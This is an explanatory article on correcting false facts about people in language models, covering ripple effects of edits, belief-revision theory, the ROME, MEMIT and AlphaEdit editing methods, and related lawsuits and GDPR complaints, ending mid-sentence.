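# Correcting a fact about a person in a language model: do related beliefs change too?

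## False facts about people in language models, and what an edit is

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, produce fluent answers about people, but some of those answers are false. A model may give the wrong birth date for a politician, the wrong employer for an economist or, in the worst cases, a criminal record for someone who has none. Retraining a large model from scratch to fix one such error would be too expensive, so since the early 2020s researchers have worked on changing single facts in a finished model. This is called knowledge editing, or model editing.

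Correcting a fact about a person is difficult because other facts follow from it. For example, a model might give the employer of Nora Veld, an invented economist, as Harbour Fund, an investment firm in Rotterdam whose director is Tomas Lind. She actually works for the Calder Institute, a public research institute in Glasgow whose director is Ines Roth, and has never worked for Harbour Fund. Someone edits the model, asks "Who employs Nora Veld?" and gets the right answer. The edited model may still not place her in Glasgow or give Roth as her director, and those changes are harder to achieve.

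### How a model gets from a question to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token, while an unusual surname may split into two or three. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An answer about Nora Veld that is twenty tokens long therefore takes twenty rounds, and none of them involves looking up a file on her.

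The model computes its output using billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts them a little at a time until the model predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. After that, the weights normally stay fixed, so the model uses the same ones for every user and every question.

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer revises them. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. In the first layers, the hidden state at "Veld" reflects little beyond the token itself. In later layers, it can also carry information about the person.

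A layer has two main parts, attention and the MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it computes how much each earlier token should count and mixes in information from those tokens accordingly. The last token of "The employer of Nora Veld is" can therefore carry information from her name. The MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the hidden state by a large matrix of weights, applies a simple non-linear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back to the hidden state. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier findings that these blocks can be treated as a kind of memory, in which a pattern such as a name is the key and the associated information is the value. Several editing methods are based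 on this view and rewrite the value.

### Facts in the weights and facts in the text

If a user asks only "Who employs Nora Veld?", any information about her has to come from the model's weights. If the prompt also contains the sentence "Nora Veld works for the Calder Institute", attention can carry the institute's name from that sentence to the answer, even if the weights hold nothing about her. Researchers call this in-context editing. It works only while the sentence is in the prompt, so when the next user asks without it, the model again answers "Harbour Fund".

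Many products now add such text automatically. Google describes the technique, retrieval-augmented generation, as retrieving relevant pages from its search index and generating a response from the information in them. If such a product gives a false answer, a page may be wrong, the model may have garbled a correct page, or the weights may have supplied something that no page contained. A true answer is also hard to trace, because the weights may be correct or a correct page may have made up for an error in them.

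An edit, in the strict sense, is a change to a trained model's weights meant to change one fact in the model's output. Text in the prompt can temporarily have the same effect and is a useful comparison, but it doesn't change the weights.

### Writing a fact as a triple

Researchers need an exact way to say which fact they mean, and the usual one is the triple: a subject, a relation and an object, or (s, r, o). The model's error about Veld is

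(Nora Veld, employer, Harbour Fund)

and an edit replaces the object while keeping the subject and the relation:

(s, r, o) → (s, r, o*)

(Nora Veld, employer, Harbour Fund) → (Nora Veld, employer, Calder Institute)

Cohen and colleagues call this case modification and distinguish it from injection, where the edit supplies a fact the model didn't have. Whether a new fact should replace an old one depends on the type of relation. A new date of birth must replace the old one because a person has only one, while a new sibling should be added to any existing siblings. Employment can work either way, since some people hold two jobs. Veld holds only one, so the edit has to remove Harbour Fund as well as add the Calder Institute.

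The triple is a notation for describing facts, and nothing in the weights looks like a row in a table. Researchers usually conclude that a model "has" a triple because it produces the right object for several prompts that express the subject and the relation. This tests behaviour on only a narrow range of questions, and the field has traditionally judged edits in a similarly narrow way.

### Three standard checks, and the gap they leave

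The first check, efficacy, tests whether the edited model completes "Nora Veld works for" with the new object. The second, called paraphrasing or generalisation, tests other wordings of the prompt, because an edit that works for only one wording is of little use. The third, called specificity or locality, tests whether the model's answers about unrelated facts stay the same.

Two test sets have done the most to make this routine standard. zsRE consists of questions about particular relations, such as "In which country is x?", and paraphrases written by people. CounterFact uses improbable edits, such as moving the Louvre from Paris to Rome, so that a model is unlikely to give the new answer without the edit. It also includes a test in which the edited model writes freely about the subject. The test measures whether the text has become repetitive and whether it resembles text about other things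 that share the new property. The resemblance measure comes closer to testing the consequences of an edit, but it scores the passage as a whole, not whether any particular consequence is right.

Applied to Nora Veld, the three checks cover the first three questions here and none of the others.

| Question | Right answer after the edit | Check that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Who employs Nora Veld? | Calder Institute | Direct question |
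| Which organisation does Nora Veld work for? | Calder Institute | Paraphrase |
| Who employs Tomas Lind? | Harbour Fund, as before | Unrelated fact |
| In which city does Nora Veld work? | Glasgow, no longer Rotterdam | None |
| Who is the director of Nora Veld's employer? | Ines Roth, no longer Tomas Lind | None |
| Does Nora Veld work for an investment firm? | No, where it was yes | None |

The direct question and the paraphrase both test the triple that the edit changed, while the question about Lind tests a triple that should stay the same. The remaining questions test entailed claims, which must be true if the edited fact and other known facts are true. The standard routine doesn't test facts that nobody edited but that should change anyway. An edit could therefore get full marks even if the model's answers still placed Veld in Rotterdam, working under Lind.

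What follows logically from an edited fact also depends on other known facts. Veld's job at the Calder Institute implies that she works in Glasgow only if the institute's staff work there. If the institute let her stay in Rotterdam, the model's old belief about her city would still be correct, and changing it would introduce an error.

Cohen and colleagues studied whether editing one fact in a model also changes the facts that depend on it. If an edit moves the footballer Lionel Messi from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, for example, his league and country of residence may have to change too, while other facts about him should not. They call the set of facts that must change, appear or disappear after an edit its ripple effect. To test for it, they sorted the relevant facts into six kinds and built a benchmark of about 5,000 edits. Three well-known editing methods, tried on five models,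 were good at changing the target fact but often failed on the facts that followed from it. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of the three, but still left plenty of room for improvement. The results show that a model can answer the direct question correctly after an edit and still get related facts wrong, but they don't show how common this is now, because the methods and models date from 2023.

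### A dispute over false answers: *Keene v. Google*

James Keene's lawsuit against Google illustrates what is at stake for a real person. Keene is an author and television producer. In 1997 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to distribute drugs and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he agreed to gather evidence against a suspected serial killer as an FBI informant inside prison, and the conviction later came off his record. His memoir became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*.

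The suit concerns AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries in Google's search results. Keene alleges that at least four of them contained falsehoods about him between 24 May and 27 June 2025. One stated that he was serving a life sentence without parole for multiple convictions, and another identified the crime as the murders of three women. Both allegedly appeared in response to a search for "Jimmy Keene net worth", according to the court's ruling of 14 September 2026, which the law professor Eugene Volokh excerpted in Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026). Each overview cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false statements. Keene says that he complained three times and that Google apologised each time and attributed the errors to its AI.

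Google argued that the overviews carry a disclaimer that they may be wrong, and that readers could check the linked page. Judge Thomas Durkin let the claims over three of the four overviews go forward. At this stage a judge has to take the plaintiff's well-pleaded facts as true, so Durkin did not decide whether events happened as Keene describes them.

Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene also alleges that Google's answer about his net worth stated that the name "refers to a criminal, not a celebrity with a known net worth". If the allegation is right, false information about who Keene is had spread to an answer about his finances, and a repair aimed at the words "life sentence" might not have corrected it.

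He also alleges that false statements kept appearing through late September 2026, and that most of the later ones were new. An overview in July 2026 allegedly called him a "successful drug/gun dealer", and one in September a "former drug-dealing kingpin". Keene says he never sold guns and was never a kingpin. He now dates a statement about life imprisonment in Butner, North Carolina, to 15 June 2026, but the September ruling lists the same statement among those of 2025, so it may have recurred or one of the dates may be wrong. The account of the 2026 statements comes from a small news site's report on the complaint. Google had not answered the new allegations when that report appeared in mid-October.

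None of this is evidence about weight edits. AI Overviews, as Google describes them, combine a customised Gemini model with the company's existing search systems. The falsehoods were not on the cited Wikipedia page, which suggests that they arose elsewhere, but they could have come from the model's weights, another page or confusion between two men in the same story. It is also unclear from the ruling what Google changed after Keene complained, if anything. The case does illustrate the problem that someone who reports a false statement must then worry about related ones.

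### The right to a correction

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have errors rectified. The privacy group noyb has used it in two complaints against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The first concerned a wrong birth date for a public figure, whom Fortune (2024) identified as noyb's founder, Max Schrems. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), the company said it could block answers to prompts containing his name, but only by blocking everything about him.

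The second complaint, from March 2025, concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT falsely described as having murdered two of his children. The story stopped appearing once ChatGPT began to search the web for people's names. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) objects that the model may still contain the falsehood, and noyb wants the regulator to order OpenAI to fine-tune the model, or train it further, until the error is gone. Both cases have moved to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a log of the first case, still listed it as pending in late 2025, and Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, described the Irish regulator as handling the second in October 2026.

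### Patch or world model

Blocking a name or supplying a correct web page leaves the false fact in the model's weights. Editing the weights is meant to correct the fact itself, but it can fall short in a similar way. A patch is an edit that changes the answer to some wordings of a question but not the answers to other questions that depend on the same fact. After a patch, the model gives the Calder Institute as Veld's employer but still places her in Rotterdam.

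The alternative supposes that the language model has a world model, meaning shared internal information that it uses to answer different questions about the same thing. If the answers about Veld's city and her director both draw on one representation of where she works, then changing that representation should change both answers. Whether models work this way is an empirical question. A model might instead store the same fact several times, in forms that serve different kinds of question, and an edit might change some of the copies and miss the rest. For any method of correcting a fact about a person, we therefore need to find out whether the edit changes the world model or only some of the answers.

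## Listing what must change when the fact changes

To judge whether an edit has changed more than one answer, someone must first list the other answers that should change. The list follows logically from some facts but not from others. An error about Nora Veld that is more serious than a wrong employer illustrates both cases.

In 2018 somebody stole two million euros from Harbour Fund. When a user asks a language model about the case, the model answers that a court convicted Nora Veld of the theft. The court actually convicted Paul Brandt, the fund's treasurer. Veld was the auditor who reported the theft. She worked at the time for an outside accounting firm that checked the fund's books. She gave evidence at the trial in Rotterdam and later joined the Calder Institute.

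### Denying the claim or replacing it

The correction can take the form of a denial:

"Nora Veld was not convicted of the Harbour Fund theft."

It can also take the form of a replacement:

"Paul Brandt was convicted of the Harbour Fund theft. Nora Veld was the auditor who reported it."

The replacement goes easily into triples, though it takes two of them because it concerns two people:

(Nora Veld, role in the theft case, convicted thief) → (Nora Veld, role in the theft case, reporting auditor)

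(Harbour Fund theft, person convicted, Nora Veld) → (Harbour Fund theft, person convicted, Paul Brandt)

The denial has no new object to put after the arrow. Cohen and colleagues write ∅ for an object that a model lacks, so one could try (Nora Veld, role in the theft case, ∅), but this is weaker than a denial. A model with no information about Veld's role should answer "I don't know" when asked whether the court convicted her, and the right answer is "no". Park, Lim and Choi (2026) make the same distinction in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, where withdrawing a claim Q removes it without adding not-Q.

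Logicians treat replacing one belief with another as a separate operation. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), K is the set of everything a person believes, and K[p/q] is the set after q replaces p. The new set must contain q and not p. An edit can meet one of these conditions and miss the other. For example, a model's answers could correctly include Brandt's conviction but still include Veld's, since a court can convict two people of the same theft.

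The same entry separates revision, where new information shows that a belief was wrong, from updating, where the world has changed. Suppose a table holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. A report that it holds a book rules out the magazine, but if someone reports having just put a book there, the magazine could still be there too. Messi's move to Inter Miami is an update, so it remains true that he once played for Paris Saint-Germain. Veld's correction is a revision, so answers about the past have to change as well. However, "Paul Brandt was convicted" clears Veld only if it is read as a correction, and leaves her conviction standing if it is read as later news. The safest wording therefore denies the old fact as well as stating the new one.

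### Six kinds of test question

Cohen and colleagues give a formula for each of six kinds of related fact, all within two steps of the subject or object of an edit (s, r, o) → (s, r, o*). In their running example, the edit gives the musician Prince a sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

Logical generalisation covers facts that follow from a rule about the relation. Being a sibling is symmetric, so

(s, sibling, o*) ⇒ (o*, sibling, s)

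and Carminowe must gain Prince as a sibling. Other relations have other rules, and the facts that follow can concern the subject, the old object or the new one.

Compositionality I continues the chain from the object. If a further relation r′ links o to z and o* to z*, then

(s, r∘r′, z) → (s, r∘r′, z*)

where r∘r′ means r followed by r′. The professions of Prince's siblings are an example.

Compositionality II starts the chain one step earlier, from another subject s′ that r′ links to s:

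(s′, r′∘r, o) → (s′, r′∘r, o*)

The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records must change, because the founder is Prince.

Subject aliasing requires the same change under every other name s′ of the subject, such as Prince Roger Nelson:

(s′, r, o) → (s′, r, o*)

Preservation applies when a relation can have several objects. Adding a new object o* must leave (s, r, o′) true for every other object o′. For example, if an edit gives Prince a new sibling, Tyka Nelson must still be his sister.

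Relation specificity requires (s, r′, z) to stay true for every relation r′ that doesn't depend on the edited relation r. For example, Prince's mother should be the same person as before the edit.

For Veld, the edit to her role in the theft case gives these questions:

| Criterion | Test question | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who reported the Harbour Fund theft? | Someone else, or no name | Nora Veld |
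| Compositionality I | Did Nora Veld appear at the trial as a defendant or a witness? | Defendant | Witness |
| Compositionality II | What was the role of Jonas Veld's sister in the theft case? | Convicted thief | Reporting auditor |
| Subject aliasing | What was Eleonora J. Veld's role in the theft case? | Convicted thief | Reporting auditor |
| Preservation | Apart from auditing, what work has Nora Veld done? | Economist | Economist |
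| Relation specificity | Where was Nora Veld born? | Utrecht | Utrecht |

The preservation question requires a relation that can have several objects, so it tests another part of the correction, which adds "auditor" to Veld's occupations. The edit that names Brandt needs its own list.

### How long the list gets, and who writes it

Cohen and colleagues call the set of facts that must change with an edit δ its ripple effect, R(δ), and the number of facts in that set, |R(δ)|, its severity. Moving Rome from Italy to France would be a severe edit, because the country of the Colosseum and the language of the city would also have to change. Giving Prince a new sibling would change far fewer facts. Edits to famous subjects tend to be more severe because more facts are connected to them. The popular subjects in the benchmark had on average about 115 facts each in Wikidata, a public database of triples,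 compared with 13 for the randomly chosen ones.

The kind of fact matters as well as the person's fame. Few people have heard of Veld, but a conviction affects the answers to many other questions about a person, such as whether she went to prison and why she left accounting. A model that produces the false claim that Veld was convicted may well have produced false answers to those questions too.

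Cohen and colleagues wrote their rules by hand, for 54 relations. In *ChainEdit*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) extracted rules from Wikidata instead. For each relation, they sampled 10,000 linked pairs of entities and recorded which other paths often joined the same pairs. This gave 3,120 candidate rules, and a language model judged how generally each held. One rule derives a person's nationality from the country of their birthplace. This is often right, but many people hold a different nationality. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) treats the link between birthplace and citizenship as only a probability. A list built from such rules can therefore include facts that don't have to change.

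Even a correct rule may not determine which related fact must change. Suppose an edit makes Alice and Carol siblings, and the rule is that siblings have the same father. Either Alice's father must change to Carol's, or Carol's to Alice's. Dong and colleagues keep both versions and let the user choose.

They also point out that a test may rely on intermediate facts that the model doesn't have. If a model wrongly places the Calder Institute in Edinburgh, correcting Veld's employer to the institute should lead it to answer that she works in Edinburgh. That answer is false even though the edit worked. The institute's location needs a separate correction.

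### Two standards for a rational change

Hase and colleagues argue that model editing is a form of belief revision, a problem philosophers have worked on for decades without agreeing on a solution. Here, a model's "beliefs" are the answers it gives reliably, whether or not it really has beliefs. There are two main standards for how a rational person should revise beliefs.

AGM theory, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985, treats belief as all or nothing. A person's beliefs form a set K that includes everything that follows from them. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and as much else as necessary to stop p from following. Expansion, K + p, adds p and its consequences. Revision, K * p, combines the two:

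K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To accept that Veld has no conviction, a person first gives up the belief that she has one and anything that implies it, then adds the correction.

The aim is to give up as few beliefs as possible, but logic often doesn't determine which ones. Suppose a model's answers include "Veld served a year in prison" and "only people with convictions serve prison sentences". If Veld has no convictions, one of these must be dropped. AGM theorists rank beliefs by how hard they should be to give up, which they call entrenchment. General laws usually rank above single facts, so the claim that Veld served a year in prison should be dropped. But a correction written as a triple has no field for this ranking.

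The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a counterexample to AGM that closely resembles Veld's case. One AGM principle, recovery, requires that removing a belief and then putting it back restores everything that went with it. In the example, someone believes that George is a mass murderer, gives up the belief that he is a criminal, and then learns that he is a shoplifter. Shoplifters are criminals, so under recovery the person must believe again that George is a mass murderer. By the same reasoning, learning that Veld was convicted of dangerous driving would bring back the belief that Veld was convicted of theft. An edited model could be tested for this by mentioning a minor offence in the prompt and checking whether the model again says Veld was convicted of theft.

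Bayesian theory works with credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains, a person who learns something new lowers their credence to zero in every possibility that the new information rules out. They then multiply their credences in the remaining possibilities by a common factor so that they add up to 1, which means a possibility that was twice as likely as another remains twice as likely.

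The result of conditioning on a denial depends on the initial credences. Suppose a model's answers correspond to a credence of 90% that Veld was the thief, 6% that it was Harbour Fund's director, Tomas Lind, 1% that it was Brandt and 3% that it was someone else. Conditioning on the denial that it was Veld sets the first credence to zero and multiplies the others by ten, which raises Lind to 60% and Brandt to 10%. The calculation is correct, but the model's most likely answer is now a false accusation against Lind.

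### Many possible worlds

Hase and colleagues describe a more general version of this difficulty, the problem of many possible worlds. Suppose someone edits a model with the claim that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country, so it is unclear which nationality the model should now give for Obama. The philosopher David Lewis proposed picking the world most similar to the actual one, but for many claims no world is clearly the most similar.

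Denying a fact often leaves open what is true instead. If the British prime minister doesn't live at 10 Downing Street, they could live in many other places. "It is not the case that Nora Veld was convicted" could be true because someone else stole the money, because a court acquitted her, or because no theft took place.

I think this objection is weaker for real corrections than for the invented edits common in benchmarks. If an invented edit says that Obama and Trudeau share a nationality, nobody can look up which one it is. But when the correction is about who really stole from Harbour Fund, the answer is in the court record. If no record has the answer, the list should give "unknown" as the right answer.

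### Missing context and background beliefs

A bare triple also leaves out the fact's source and exact meaning. Hase and colleagues give the example of an edit that puts the Space Needle in London without naming a source or giving any surrounding conversation. "Nora Veld was not convicted" could mean that a court acquitted her or that prosecutors never charged her. The claim could come from a court record or from an anonymous user, and a model should not treat the two alike. Some questions are also too vague to test the correction, such as "Was Nora Veld involved in the Harbour Fund case?", because the correct answer is yes both before and after it.

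Context also determines which facts to hold fixed. In *EVEDIT*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) call these facts the deduction anchor, and they call everything that follows from the anchor and the edit together the editing boundary. They object that Cohen and colleagues implicitly hold fixed every fact that doesn't directly conflict with the edit. Under that rule, Veld's supposed year in prison would stay, because it doesn't directly contradict "she was not convicted of the Harbour Fund theft", and the two together imply that she committed some other crime. When the model's original answer is false, the anchor should contain only facts that someone has checked.

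Liu and colleagues propose editing with a description of an event instead of a bare fact. They had GPT-3.5 write descriptions for edits from CounterFact, with five questions for each. One question had to be impossible to answer from the description, so that the right response was "I don't know". A Llama 2 model generally answered with more certainty when it had the event description than when it had only the fact. That doesn't show the answers were more accurate, but the format suits a correction about a person:

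"In 2018 Nora Veld, an outside auditor, found that money was missing from Harbour Fund and reported it. A court convicted the fund's treasurer, Paul Brandt. Veld was never charged."

This makes clear why Veld was at the trial and rules out a prison sentence for the theft.

Even with full context, the right conclusion can depend on background beliefs. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so seeing a green apple should slightly support the claim about ravens. The amount of support depends on how many objects remain unseen. If every raven seen so far is black and the apple is the last unseen object in the world, seeing it proves the claim. If billions of objects remain, seeing it adds almost no support. Two people with different background beliefs can therefore draw different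 conclusions from the same apple and both be rational, and so can two models after the same edit.

### Consequences that are only probable

Could Nora Veld sit on a charity's board? A conviction for theft would count heavily against her, so the correction makes a yes more likely. It doesn't entail one, because the charity might want a lawyer or have no vacancy. The Bayesian calculation is a weighted average:

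P(board) = P(board | convicted) × P(convicted) + P(board | not convicted) × P(not convicted)

Suppose a model's answers imply a 5% chance that a charity would accept Veld onto its board if she has the conviction, and a 60% chance if she doesn't. If a correction lowers the model's probability that she was convicted from 95% to 2%, her overall chance of joining the board rises from about 8% to 59%. If another model's answers imply only a 20% chance without the conviction, the same correction raises her overall chance from about 6% to 20%. Both models have responded correctly, but a test that requires a plain "yes" would fail the second because of its views about charities.

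Such probabilities are hard to label. Hase and colleagues ask how likely it is that a newly discovered species is venomous, given that it is a vertebrate. Most people don't know, experts may reasonably disagree, and people are poor at putting numbers on uncertain claims. If annotators fall into two groups that disagree, their average answer may match nobody's view.

To determine exactly what should change after an edit, Hase and colleagues used Wikidata to generate an artificial text of 204 million tokens in which some facts made others more likely. For example, where a person studied affected their likely occupation. They trained a model with 83 million weights on this text from scratch and calculated the correct probabilities with a separate Bayesian model. One edit gave the writer Grace Stone Coates a different university, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood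 producer to politician. The edited model gave the new university but didn't change her occupation to politician.

The edited model always gave the edited fact correctly. But when an edit should have changed the most likely answer to a dependent question, the model answered that question correctly 1% of the time. This figure comes from one editing method tested on a tiny model, so it can't be applied to large models.

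### Must change, should shift, must stay

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still sorts related facts into only two groups: a "variable" set to update and a "preserved" set to leave alone. The question about the charity's board doesn't fit in either group.

*Event-level Knowledge Editing* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to what a correction about a person needs. Its benchmark has 1,515 events, with separate questions about facts and about tendencies. In one invented event, Messi leaves Inter Miami for Inter Milan. His league changes, the captain of Inter Miami becomes unknown and Inter Milan's ticket revenue probably goes up. In the multiple-choice version, a tendency question has three options, so a model doesn't have to produce an exact probability. Annotators checked every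 test question twice and reached 95.6% agreement, so people can apparently agree on which way a fact should shift even when they couldn't agree on an exact probability.

We can apply the same idea to make the list for Veld. We write the correction as an event and decide which checked facts to hold fixed. Then we ask whether each related answer the model gave before the edit could still be true.

The old answer to a related question must change if the correction rules it out, and the new answer may be "unknown". If the correction only makes the old answer more or less likely, its probability should shift, and a test should check only the direction of the shift. The old answer must stay if the correction has no bearing on it or if other facts still support it.

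| Question | Group | Right result after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Who was convicted of the Harbour Fund theft? | Must change | Paul Brandt, and no longer Nora Veld |
| Did Nora Veld go to prison for the theft? | Must change | No |
| Could Nora Veld sit on a charity's board? | Should shift | More likely than before |
| Was Nora Veld at the trial in Rotterdam? | Must stay | Yes |
| Where was Nora Veld born? | Must stay | Utrecht |

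The answer to the question about the trial stays the same after the correction, because Veld was there as a witness. The question is easy to put in the wrong group because the model may have inferred that she was in the courtroom from the belief that she was the defendant, which the correction removes.

Park and colleagues found that language models often get this kind of case wrong when the evidence is in the prompt. In their simplest task, a model had to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. The researchers then withdrew the priority. When this made a different candidate the right choice, ten models switched correctly 93.1% of the time on average. When the original candidate also had the highest score, so the answer should have stayed the same, the models were right only 46.7% of the time. Accuracy in these cases rose to 74.5% when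 the models could write out brief reasoning. Weight edits may fail differently, but a list for Veld should still include several true claims that the false conviction used to support, because a correction that is too broad could remove those too.

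## Overwriting the stored association in the weights

After listing what must change for Nora Veld, the editor has to choose a way to edit the model. In one family of methods, called locate-and-edit, researchers look for the layers where a fact seems to be stored and overwrite the association there. The editor supplies a prompt, such as "Nora Veld's role in the Harbour Fund theft was", and a new ending, "reporting auditor". An algorithm then computes which weights to change and by how much.

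Most later methods build on ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, along with causal tracing, a technique for finding where a model recalls a fact.

### Causal tracing

Causal tracing measures how much each hidden state contributes to a right answer. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, continues with "Seattle". The researchers run this prompt three times:

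1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, and "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again, but at one token and one layer they put back the hidden state from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

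If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored state must have carried information about the answer. Its effect is

P(Seattle, name corrupted, one state restored) − P(Seattle, name corrupted)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one hidden state recovered up to 8.7 of those points, with the largest recovery at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name. Restoring states in the final layers at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, as expected, because the model produces its answer from there.

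Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of the MLP blocks and the attention blocks separately. At the last token of the name, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention outputs. They proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers take in the name and add information about the subject, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. For Nora Veld, the information would be added at "Veld", before the model has processed the rest of the sentence.

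### Finding the key, the value and the new matrix

ROME changes W, the second of the two matrices in an MLP block. The key, k, is the vector that enters W, and the value, v = Wk, is the vector that comes out. A single matrix can hold many associations because it turns different keys into different values. Editing a fact requires the key for the person, a value that leads to the new answer, and a new matrix W′ that turns that key into that value.

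The key, k*, is the vector that enters W at the last token of "Nora Veld". It varies a little with the preceding text, so ROME places the name after 50 short random texts and averages the resulting vectors.

To find the value, v*, ROME keeps the weights fixed and replaces the block's output at that token with a trial vector. Gradient descent adjusts the vector until the model gives "reporting auditor" a high probability. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Nora Veld is a", so that the edit doesn't alter what kind of thing she is. This could hinder a correction like hers, because if the unedited model continues that phrase with "convicted thief", the penalty favours keeping that answer.

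The new matrix is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Here v* − Wk* is the difference between the new value and the old one. C, which Meng and colleagues estimated from a sample of Wikipedia, summarises the keys that other text produces. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying a column by a row gives a matrix of rank one, which is where the method gets its name. The formula makes W′k* equal to v* while changing the values of the sampled keys as little as possible.

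The formula also determines what happens to any other key, k:

W′k = Wk + share × (v* − Wk*)

share = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The share is 1 for k* itself and 0 for a key that the edit doesn't affect.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Real keys contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the edit works. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that before the edit every value equals its key. Suppose "Nora Veld" has the key k* = (1, 0) and the new value is v* = (−1, 0). Then

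v* − Wk* = (−1, 0) − (1, 0) = (−2, 0)

(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* = 1

W′ = [[1, 0], [0, 1]] + [[−2, 0], [0, 0]] = [[−1, 0], [0, 1]]

The other keys below are also invented.

| Text | Key | Value before | Value after | Share of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nora Veld" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 100% |
| "the economist Nora Veld" | (0.9, 0.3) | (0.9, 0.3) | (−0.9, 0.3) | 90% |
| "the auditor of the Harbour Fund" | (0.2, 1) | (0.2, 1) | (−0.2, 1) | 20% |
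| "Harbour Fund" | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0% |

The edit turns the value for "Nora Veld" by 180 degrees, but it turns the value for "the auditor of the Harbour Fund" by only about 23 degrees and leaves the value for "Harbour Fund" unchanged. Later layers therefore receive much the same information about the auditor as before, so the model may still answer that the auditor went to prison.

The description gets a small share of the edit because ROME takes the key from the last token of the subject. That token is "Fund" in the description, so its key is likely to resemble the company's key more than Veld's. A later layer may identify the auditor as Veld, but that happens after the edited block.

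The edit also works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. Likewise, an edit to Veld's role doesn't change the model's answer when asked who was convicted of the theft. That answer needs its own edit, with the theft as the subject and Paul Brandt as the new object.

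The matrix C matters when keys from other text lie more along some directions than others. Suppose C = [[4, 0], [0, 1]], so other keys are concentrated along the first direction, and the person's key is (1, 1). The key (1, 0) then gets 20% of the edit, compared with 50% if C were the identity. ROME puts more of the change into directions that are rare in other text, which helps protect unrelated facts.

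Meng and colleagues also edited GPT-2 XL to change the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. In response to different prompts, the edited model wrote that Curie had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and that he had invented the first vaccine. It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy, as it had before the edit. The edit affected other text about Curie, but the model made up details to fit the new fact. A model edited to call Veld an auditor could likewise invent clients or reports for her.

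### MEMIT: several facts over several layers

ROME makes one edit at a time, and Veld's correction needs at least two. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which can make thousands together. In each layer it solves

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where Δ is the change to W, the columns of K₁ are the keys for all the edits, and R contains the differences between the new and old values. C₀ is a weighted summary of the keys for existing facts, and a larger weight gives those facts more protection.

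*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies the main difference between the two methods. ROME requires the new association to hold exactly, while MEMIT balances new associations against old ones. In the example above, with C₀ equal to the identity, MEMIT's formula gives W′ = [[0, 0], [0, 1]]. The value for "Nora Veld" moves from (1, 0) to (0, 0), only halfway to (−1, 0). A smaller weight on old facts would bring it closer.

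MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, it edits layers 3 to 8. It first finds the hidden state that layer 8 should produce for the new fact. It then edits layer 3 to make up a sixth of the difference between layer 8's current state and that target, layer 4 to make up a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 makes up the rest. MEMIT recalculates the hidden states after each edit because a change in one layer affects the layers above it.

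The edits must not contradict each other. "Reporting auditor" and "witness" can't both be objects of the same relation for Veld, so her part in the trial needs its own relation.

### AlphaEdit: protecting stored facts

A compromise between new and old facts can still disturb the old ones, especially after many edits. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent this by restricting the directions in which the matrix can change. They take keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, stack them in a matrix K₀ and find the directions that those keys hardly use. A projection matrix P confines the update to these directions, so that

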